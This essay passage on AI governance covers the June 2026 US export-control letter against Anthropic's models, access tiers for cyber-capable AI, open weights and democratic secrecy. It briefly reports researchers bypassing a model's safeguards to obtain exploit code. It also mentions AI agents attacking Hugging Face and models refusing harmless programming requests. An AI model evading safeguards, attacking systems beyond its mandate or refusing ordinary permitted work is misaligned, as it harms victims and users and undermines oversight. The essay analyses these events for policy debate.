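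### The letter of 12 June

The American government's declared policy was to regulate AI lightly. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order expressly ruled out reading any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models. It called for a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The tests used to decide which models qualify are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation.

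A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

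The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. The public learned of it from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official then confirmed the department had sent it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

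Officials call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter. Commerce normally restricts exports by publishing a rule, but with an is-informed letter it privately tells one company that a certain export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

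It makes sense for officials to act privately and quickly when they discover that a shipment is about to reach a foreign army. But the Anthropic letter concerned no particular customer, and it cut off most people in the world from a product that anyone could buy the day before.

### The dispute over the letter

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same flaws in the company's tests, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If so, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero, but Anthropic was judging its own product. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited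 return of Anthropic's Mythos* relays the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

It is also doubtful that Commerce had the power it used. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out several difficulties:

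- The statute covers information that someone needs in order to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never holds the model.
- Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it did not yet have that power.
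- The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from everywhere.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the listed organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios, which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A listed organisation could therefore lose access without having done anything wrong.

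Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

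In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the first letter and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. Kessler would not confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, but he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, which is the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

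According to Anthropic, researchers at the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have held this view and still been alarmed by the Amazon report, or it may have tested the safeguards only after the letter went out. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the government's assessment.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone. Another Democrat asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". After the events of June, companies may feel they have little choice about volunteering.

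The government had more standing to act than Anthropic did, because Lutnick holds a public office and claimed a power under a statute passed by Congress. Legislators could also question Kessler and threaten his budget, but they had no similar power over who joined Glasswing. However, an official has only the authority the law grants, and may be right that something should be restricted without having the power to restrict it. The government also cut off foreign customers, who had no vote in electing it.

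### Astra and the October criteria

The government influenced other releases more quietly. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. According to Axios, OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

In September OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra by ability, planning to release the model widely but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI explained its reasons in detail in *Path to Astra* (2026), which reports that in expert-led tests Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the safeguards in the ordinary version would at first obstruct some legitimate work, including defensive work, so the restriction could hinder defenders outside the chosen group.

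Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the American government, companies in OpenAI's existing programme for trusted security users, and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. It may have had a good reason, since a list of testers would help anyone trying to steal access to Astra, but it could still publish the rules it used to choose them. OpenAI also regards cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so some of the organisations it was choosing from were future customers.

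The next month Anthropic published much fuller rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers of access:

- Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks, is open to individuals who can prove their identity. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for authorised attacks that test a system's security, is open only to organisations. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.
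- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application together with the American government.

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Glasswing's existing members moved into the top tier. A team that tests Kenya's power grid now needs approval from a Californian company that consults a foreign government about the decision.

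| Decision | Reasons published | Criteria stated | Appeal | People affected represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April | Yes, in detail | Only broadly | None announced | Not in the choice of partners |
| Letter of 12 June | No | No | Licence application or lawsuit | Americans, through their government |
| List of 26 June | Only in a private letter that reporters saw | None made public | None announced | Americans, through their government |
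| Astra, September | Yes, in detail | Only broadly | None announced | Not in the choice of testers |
| Anthropic's programme, October | Yes | Yes, in detail | New application to the same company | American government, in the top tier only |

On reasons and criteria the companies did better than the government, although the government had the stronger claim to decide.

### Who may choose the defenders?

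When a company gives a hacking model to only some organisations, it decides who can repair their computers before attackers have similar tools. Arguably, no private company can legitimately make that decision, even if it would choose well.

The argument is strongest when we try to write a rule for the company. Even a rule like "credible defenders first" requires somebody to decide who counts. An American company may think first of systems that American customers use. In another country, the most credible defender might be the government's own cybersecurity agency, unless that government also spies on its opposition. If two factions both claim to govern a country, giving the model to one strengthens that faction against the other. An allied democracy may begin to jail journalists after its agencies have gained access. Expertise in language models does not help anyone answer these questions,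 and a company that relied on it to justify its answers would commit what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

The company's ownership of the model is a weak defense when customers have few alternatives. In April, OpenAI was also reserving its riskiest cyber functions for vetted users. In July, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model only after Anthropic's models, which Forlini describes as overly cautious, had refused its requests for help.

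A better reply is that somebody had to choose and no public body was ready to. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have immediately given attackers a way to do harm, while withholding it from everyone would have left hundreds of Firefox bugs in place for longer. Glasswing began two months before the executive order, which itself called only for a voluntary scheme. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work.

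OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make safety decisions. The compulsory testing it proposed would also favour large, rich companies, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* in The Decoder. Anthropic wrote after the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". So both companies accept in principle that a public authority should make the final decision.

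Supporters of the companies can add that the June letter shows what may happen when the state steps in. The letter interrupted the work of defenders who were using Mythos 5, over a technique that may have added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But a bad decision by the government doesn't give Anthropic the right to decide instead.

The lack of a public body justifies Anthropic's acting in April as an emergency measure, but it is a much weaker excuse for how the company acted over the following months. Anthropic published detailed criteria on 6 October, six months after it began choosing organisations. Even a page of rough rules in April would have let the organisations it left out see why and point out mistakes.

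Anthropic could also have shared the decision without a new institution, by asking health ministries or national cybersecurity agencies to nominate hospitals and water companies. It would still have needed the right to refuse any nominee that could not keep the model secure, because some governments would have nominated their own spies. But a hospital that was left out could have complained to its own ministry, which is at least accountable to voters.

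Some organisations can benefit from restricted models without being given access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes security firms that use the company's restricted models on their customers' behalf. A hospital that can afford it can hire one of these firms.

### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to choose who uses it, which is why Gladstein and Ng expected dissidents and foreign governments to want such models. A government that wants a say in who uses a model has to take part before the release.

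By July, speculation was growing that the Trump administration would restrict open models. On 24 July, a group of American technology companies published a letter opposing such restrictions. Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the letter urged the United States to build its own "strong, open ecosystem" and avoid premature restrictions that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions but doesn't indicate when they would be appropriate.

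In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that "they could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse". The passage does not mention open weights, but the warning applies especially to them because users can try to remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that defenders had to adapt quickly, and did not ask there for a ban on such releases.

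The White House completed its voluntary testing scheme at the start of August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the scheme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Companies were to submit these models for testing before release, and executives thought it would be risky to refuse. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House did not intend to publish the scheme, and that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

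The exemption for open models seems backwards, because a company can switch off a closed model when testers find a problem, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. The government could have argued that American open models were well behind the best closed ones. If an open model can do only what closed models could do six months earlier, officials have already tested similar abilities. That argument holds only while the gap lasts, and only if somebody checks each new open model before its weights go online.

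The secrecy is harder to defend. In October, Conner (2026) called the scheme a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that the administration had still not released it. The public did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials may need to hide the details of a hacking test so that developers can't train their models to pass it, but they don't need to hide who has to take it.

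Other official statements did little to settle the question. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese models after a seven-month investigation. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, its 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also proposed a national effort to build American open-weight models, because the chairmen found none that matched the Chinese models on price and performance.

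The chairmen were mainly worried about dependence on China. Their report did not show that the Chinese models used by the three companies they examined, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had led to a cyberattack or a leak. Their proposed bans would do little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can download a model whether or not a federal agency may use it. But a power company under attack might lose the kind of fallback Hugging Face relied on, unless a comparable American model was available.

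None of these recommendations had become law when the newspaper reported on them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. As of 1 December, a Democratic representative was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build new ones. A group of business leaders also proposed giving the government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Such a law would authorize roughly what Lutnick tried to do by letter.

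The next day the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A law passed after open debate would have a better claim to bind American developers than a private letter or an unpublished scheme, but it would not bind the Chinese developers who, according to Chow, dominate open-weight AI.

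## Can a public authorise secrets it cannot see?

A parliament can openly debate a law on dangerous AI research, but the officials who apply it have to keep the research secret, so voters must judge decisions about papers they can't read. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Some policies fail once people know about them. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that citizens can't assess these policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process". A democracy may need such secrets to do what its voters want, but it may lose control of its officials because citizens can't hold them to account for what they don't know.

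### Second-order publicity

Thompson defends some secrecy on two conditions, which Mokrosinska (2018) sets out in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*. The secrecy must be necessary, and it must meet second-order publicity, which means that officials may hide the content of a secret but must make public the rules and reasons for keeping it.

Teachers keep exam questions secret until the day of the exam, because it would be worthless otherwise. But parents know that there is an exam, what it covers and who sets it, and afterwards they can read the questions and complain if one was unfair. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes a similar standard from a book by Thompson and Amy Gutmann. Under it, officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens can then decide in advance whether the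 policy is justified, and review the details once officials have carried it out.

A parliament could likewise announce that an agency may delay papers that make hospitals much easier to attack, and publish how the agency judges them and the maximum delay, without disclosing the papers themselves. This comes closer to meeting Estlund's requirement than an expert's assurance does, since people who distrust the experts could still accept the rule. The American government's letters of June 2026 failed the test because the Commerce Department published neither its criteria nor its reasons.

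Kant proposed a related test, under which the rule behind an action must be able to survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a hypothetical test might allow actual secrecy. An official can apply Kant's test privately by imagining the public's response, and will probably imagine a favourable one. Thompson's version is more demanding because someone has to publish the rule and hear the objections.

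Mokrosinska gives a reason to think that a law of this kind does authorise secrets. People disagree about which information they need, so a democratic decision has to settle what officials must disclose. That decision also settles what officials may withhold, so it is the source of both the public's right to know and the state's secrets. The state may draw the line to suit itself, so citizens need somebody who can hold officials to it. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia because its intelligence agency had refused to obey an order from the country's own information commissioner to release some records.

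Necessity alone would not be enough to authorise secrecy. Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that if officials may override accountability whenever a threat is serious enough, each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower that threshold. The British government blocked the release of cabinet minutes about the Iraq war with a veto reserved for exceptional cases, and the Information Commissioner remarked that cabinet minutes would apparently always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska allows that a community may later be glad that officials broke the rules, but denies that this gives them authority after the fact.

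She doubts that law can fully contain emergencies either, since a government can claim that a new crisis justifies suspending the rules for crises. This is a strong objection to an open-ended power to restrict whatever is dangerous, but a weaker one to a power to delay a paper for 30 days, because an official who wanted to go further would have to break a clear, public limit.

### Secret interpretations and friendly overseers

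Officials can follow a public rule in name while giving it a secret meaning. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, let the American government obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation, but for years citizens did not know what officials took "relevant" to mean. In June 2013 the *Guardian* revealed that a secret court had ordered a telephone company to keep handing over its customers' call records, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that challenged the programme. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2015 an appeals court found the government had not shown that records collected in bulk were relevant to an investigation. Congress banned the bulk collection a few weeks later.

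A law on AI research could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it let an agency delay papers that "substantially" help attackers, and the agency privately decided that a 1% improvement was substantial. The public would be living under a different rule from the one it approved. To prevent this, the agency would have to publish its interpretation too, preferably as a numerical threshold.

Sagar raises the harder objection that explaining a secret can itself do harm, and that the officials who keep the secret usually judge how much harm. They can always answer that an explanation would be too dangerous, or give one so general that it explains nothing. When he wrote in 2007, American governments had refused for half a century to give even general information about the intelligence budget.

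This objection is serious for individual papers, since news that someone has found a way to attack hospitals may prompt others to look for it. It has little force against publishing criteria, because a limit on acceptable risk doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Chinen sensibly suggests heavily discounting officials' argument for secrecy when they stay vague and can't answer hard questions about it.

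Voters can also send representatives to look at the secrets for them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein as saying of the Senate's intelligence committee, "We are the public." Sagar thinks such committees move the danger of abuse to a different place. A member of an ordinary committee who discovers wrongdoing can tell the newspapers, but a member of a secret committee is not allowed to. A majority from the president's party may protect him, and a majority from the other party may use what it learns to embarrass him. American judges can also re-examine whether a document deserves to be secret, but they have nearly always deferred to the officials who classified it.

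Overseers also depend on the people they oversee. Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the Senate committee, wrote in 1992 that the committee relied especially on information from the intelligence agencies, as the Federation of American Scientists recalls. In the R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*, Mieke Eoyang, a former House committee staffer, worries about colleagues who come from the agencies, go back to them, and have favourite programmes. She says agency leaders answer a question only if somebody asks it precisely. The same could easily happen in AI, where many of the people able to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or would like to.

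Random inspection can reduce the dependence. Suppose an agency restricts 200 papers in a year, ten of them without justification. An inspector who draws 40 of the papers at random has about a 90% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If she has come to share the agency's outlook and recognises only half of the unjustified restrictions she reads, she still has about a 66% chance of catching at least one. If the agency chooses the 40 papers, it can make sure she sees none of the ten.

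Later disclosure also has problems. Officials can destroy documents, as they did in the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, and a new government may release only what embarrasses the old one. Sagar worries most that nobody can predict when a secret will become harmless, so someone in government has to decide, and that person may have something to hide. It is easier to predict when a secret will become harmless in AI research than in diplomacy, because open-weight models have caught up with restricted ones within months and programmers can fix many of the flaws that a method exploits. A legislature can therefore set an expiry date for most restrictions on AI research without great risk.

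### Review before publication

Reviewers could read a risky paper before anyone else does. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and universities, made six proposals in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), two each for researchers, heads of laboratories, and conferences and journals. It proposed that researchers disclose more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Laboratory heads would consider possible consequences early in a project and commend people who notice bad ones. Conferences and journals would consider a paper's consequences during ordinary peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

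An early review lets a group change direction, while a review at the end can only hold back finished work. But nobody in the profession has to follow these recommendations. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, did require authors in 2020 to describe the broader impact of their work. But authors who assess their own papers want to publish them, so they have a reason to play down the danger.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, uses "forbidden knowledge" to mean knowledge too sensitive or dangerous to produce or share. He offers five questions that an outside reviewer could ask about it: how much harm it could do, how soon, how hard it is to get, how much skill getting it takes, and whether anyone would notice its misuse. These are useful headings for published criteria, but they set no limits and leave out the benefits of publishing, so two reviewers could give the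 same answers and still disagree about whether to publish the paper.

Reviewers can also recommend partial publication. Hagendorff lists the options in order, from the idea alone, to an outline of the program, to the full code, to a product that anyone can use. The makers of Pluribus, an AI program that beat professional poker players, published an outline but withheld the code because they feared it would harm online poker.

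A journal reviewer cannot stop an author from publishing elsewhere. Hagendorff cites mathematicians who, when asked what they would do with a method for breaking encryption, typically said they would post it online at once. He proposes a state agency for AI that would keep some information classified while telling the public that it exists. That is close to second-order publicity, though he doesn't explain how anyone could challenge the agency's decisions.

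### Structured access and tiered access

Shevlane, who studied the release of GPT-2, uses the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without having a copy of it, as outsiders did with GPT-3. Scientists can test how the model behaves, and the developer can limit how fast anyone uses it. Hagendorff expected such access to make misuse less likely but not prevent it, and said that a side effect was to concentrate power in a few organisations. Outsiders also see only what the developer lets them see, so a researcher who wants to know why a model fails may need the weights.

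A paper can have restricted parts too. In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order for dangerous genes. The team used freely available AI tools to design altered versions of harmful proteins, entirely on a computer, and found that the screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before publishing. The improved versions caught far more of the designs, though not all.

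Anyone can read the paper and learn that the weakness existed. IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are. A researcher who wants them has to state who she is, where she works and what she needs them for. If expert reviewers approve her request, she signs an agreement not to pass the material on. The terms provide for releasing the material when that becomes safe, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

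The American government had lacked such a system for the bird flu papers in 2012. The Microsoft team was also in an easier position because it knew exactly who the defenders were and could reach them. It needed no mandate from voters, since it chose to withhold its own data. But IBBIS could not have stopped another group from publishing a similar set of designs.

### Laws that make companies disclose

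Several legislatures have put duties on the developers of the largest models without restricting research papers. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

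The law contains a fairly exact version of second-order publicity. A company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The public can see that something is hidden and read the reason, and an investigator can later compare that reason with the hidden passage. The weakness is that the company first decides what to black out, and "trade secrets" covers much that has nothing to do with danger.

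New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish their safety plans and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, relies more on officials. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office has to respect the confidentiality of what it receives, so officials may learn a great deal that European voters do not.

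All three laws come from elected legislatures, which gives them better standing than a company's promise. They mostly let companies make their own decisions but require them to explain those decisions. None gives a hospital the right to appeal when a company refuses it access to a restricted model, and none covers a small university group with a dangerous idea.

### Evaluators and employees

A published framework is more useful if someone can check whether the company follows it. California requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but does not require them to invite any. Under Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR, METR sees the secret material, and the public gets METR's conclusions and learns of any dispute over what Anthropic cut. Anthropic has promised this, but no law obliges it to keep METR on.

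An evaluator who works inside a company will get to know the staff and perhaps apply for a job there. Eoyang had the same worry about intelligence committees. A legislature could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators between companies, paying them from a levy on the whole industry, and temporarily barring them from working for companies they have examined.

Employees may know about a danger that no evaluator has asked about. Sagar argues that democracies in practice rely on leaks to uncover the abuse of state secrets, and that this makes oversight depend on private organisations and the character of individuals. A leaker also decides alone that publication is safe, the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse. A confidential channel to an official gives an employee an alternative to staying silent or telling everybody.

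Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers people whose job is to deal with such risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws, and may not know whether they apply until after she reports it.

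### Models that never leave the company

Many safeguards take effect when a developer publishes a paper or releases a model, so a company that does neither may avoid them. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and Charlotte Stix call companies' internal and often private development of AI a serious threat to society. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center, 2026), Toh argues that safeguards should cover both public releases and risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

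Suppose a company finishes a model in January that is far better than any other at breaking into networks, uses it internally, and releases it in September. If the law requires a report only on release, nobody outside the company knows for eight months that the model exists. Meanwhile, a spy could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could break into somebody's computers without being told to. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an attack like that can happen whether or not the victim is a customer.

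California's law closes part of this gap. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. In the example, an official would hear something by about April, but the public would not, because the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. The European Act is less clear, because its preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's inessential internal processes may fall outside the rules.

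Telling an official is better than telling nobody, but it has the weakness that Sagar found in secret committees. If the office reads a worrying summary and does nothing, voters won't know that it failed to act. Kokotajlo proposes that companies announce what their best internal systems can do. This would inform the public directly, but it would also show rivals what to aim for. As a compromise, a legislature could have the office publish, every quarter, how many developers hold an unreleased model above a stated level of ability, without naming them. With only a few companies in the field, people would guess which ones they were, but the count wouldn't disclose their methods.

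### Asking the public

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* describes how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its Claude models, and how OpenAI paid for research on democratic ways of governing AI. Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor, who wrote the paper, are doubtful about these efforts because the company chooses the questions, may leave out whatever threatens its business, and decides whether to follow the answers. Surveys measure what most people prefer, which can be a poor guide to a danger that falls on a few. Cohen and Suzor want affected groups to be able to organise, get information from independent sources, and challenge a decision before somebody other than the company.

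Secrecy makes all this harder, but less than one might expect. The two reviewers disagreed about the limit on risk, and a panel of citizens can recommend one without reading a dangerous paper. Parliament would still have to vote on the panel's advice, because nobody elected the panel.

The arrangements differ in who learns something, what stays hidden, and whether anyone is obliged to take part.

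| Arrangement | Who learns more | What stays hidden | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Reviewers | Whatever the author agrees to leave out | Tried, mostly voluntary |
| Structured access | Users, by testing the model | Weights and code | In commercial use, at the company's choice |
| Tiered access to a paper | Approved researchers | Sensitive data, from everyone else | Tried, by the authors' consent |
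| Published safety frameworks | Everyone | Redacted passages | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Reports on internal use | State officials | The reports, from the public | Law in California |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluator, and the public through its findings | Redacted details | A company's promise |
| Protected whistleblowing | Officials, and managers inside the company | The secret itself, from the public | Law in California |
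| Citizens' panels | The company or parliament, about people's values | The dangerous research | Tried by companies, for other questions |

### One paper, step by step

The following example, in which the paper and the law are invented, shows how a parliament might combine several of these arrangements. Four university researchers find a way to retrain small open-weight models to take over the equipment that controls a hospital's oxygen supply.

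After hearing from a citizens' panel, the parliament has passed a law under which an agency may restrict a paper only if three conditions hold:

1. Publishing it in full would add more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills at least 100 people within a year.
2. The restriction would at least halve that added risk.
3. No milder restriction would bring the risk below the limit.

The law also lists the kinds of results that researchers must submit, including tested methods of attacking hospital equipment. The agency has 14 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the researchers may publish, so officials cannot suppress a paper by delaying their decision.

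**Who classifies it.** Three specialists separately estimate the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 250 and 1 in 900. The law tells the agency to use the middle estimate, which is four times the limit. The specialists also estimate that the paper would add a risk of only 1 in 2,000 if it left out the instructions for retraining a model. An official whom parliament can question and dismiss, rather than the specialists, then compares the numbers with the limit and signs the order. Under the third condition she may not suppress the whole paper, because leaving out the instructions is enough.

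**What people can see.** The researchers publish the rest of the paper with a note that marks the gap, explains the reason for it and gives the date it will end. The note also includes the paper's submission date, so that nobody can take the credit from them. The equipment's manufacturers receive the full text at once, and other defenders can apply for it. If the agency had needed to hide the entire paper, the law would have allowed it to include the case in a quarterly count instead of publishing an individual notice, which might have drawn attackers' attention. The inspector could still have selected the case in her random sample.

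The researchers can appeal to a tribunal of a judge, a specialist who has recently worked for neither the agency nor an AI company, and a citizen chosen by lot. All three may read the instructions. If the researchers don't want to appeal, an advocate with the same access can appeal for them, because otherwise nobody might argue for openness. A hospital in any country can also appeal if the agency refuses to give it the full text, so a hospital in Kenya can get a hearing even though it still has no vote.

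**When the restriction lapses.** The order ends after six months, and only the tribunal can extend it, once, for three months. The manufacturers release a fix in the third month, and by the sixth 90% of hospitals have installed it. If the risk falls in proportion, publishing the instructions would now add a risk of about 1 in 2,500, which is below the limit, so the researchers may publish them. The remaining hospitals are still exposed and have reason to be angry, but they have had three months to install the fix, and parliament could have paid for it. If only half the hospitals had installed it, the risk would have been 1 in 500, and the tribunal could have extended the order.

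When the order ends, the agency publishes the three estimates, any dissent, and the number of people who saw the instructions. Critics can then ask why the highest estimate was nine times the lowest, and parliament can replace the official if she applied the rule badly.

The researchers could break the law and post everything on the first day. They might pay a fine, but nobody could recall the paper. A group in another country could legally publish the same instructions in the second month. The order would then lapse early, because it would hide the instructions only from people who had not yet looked for them.
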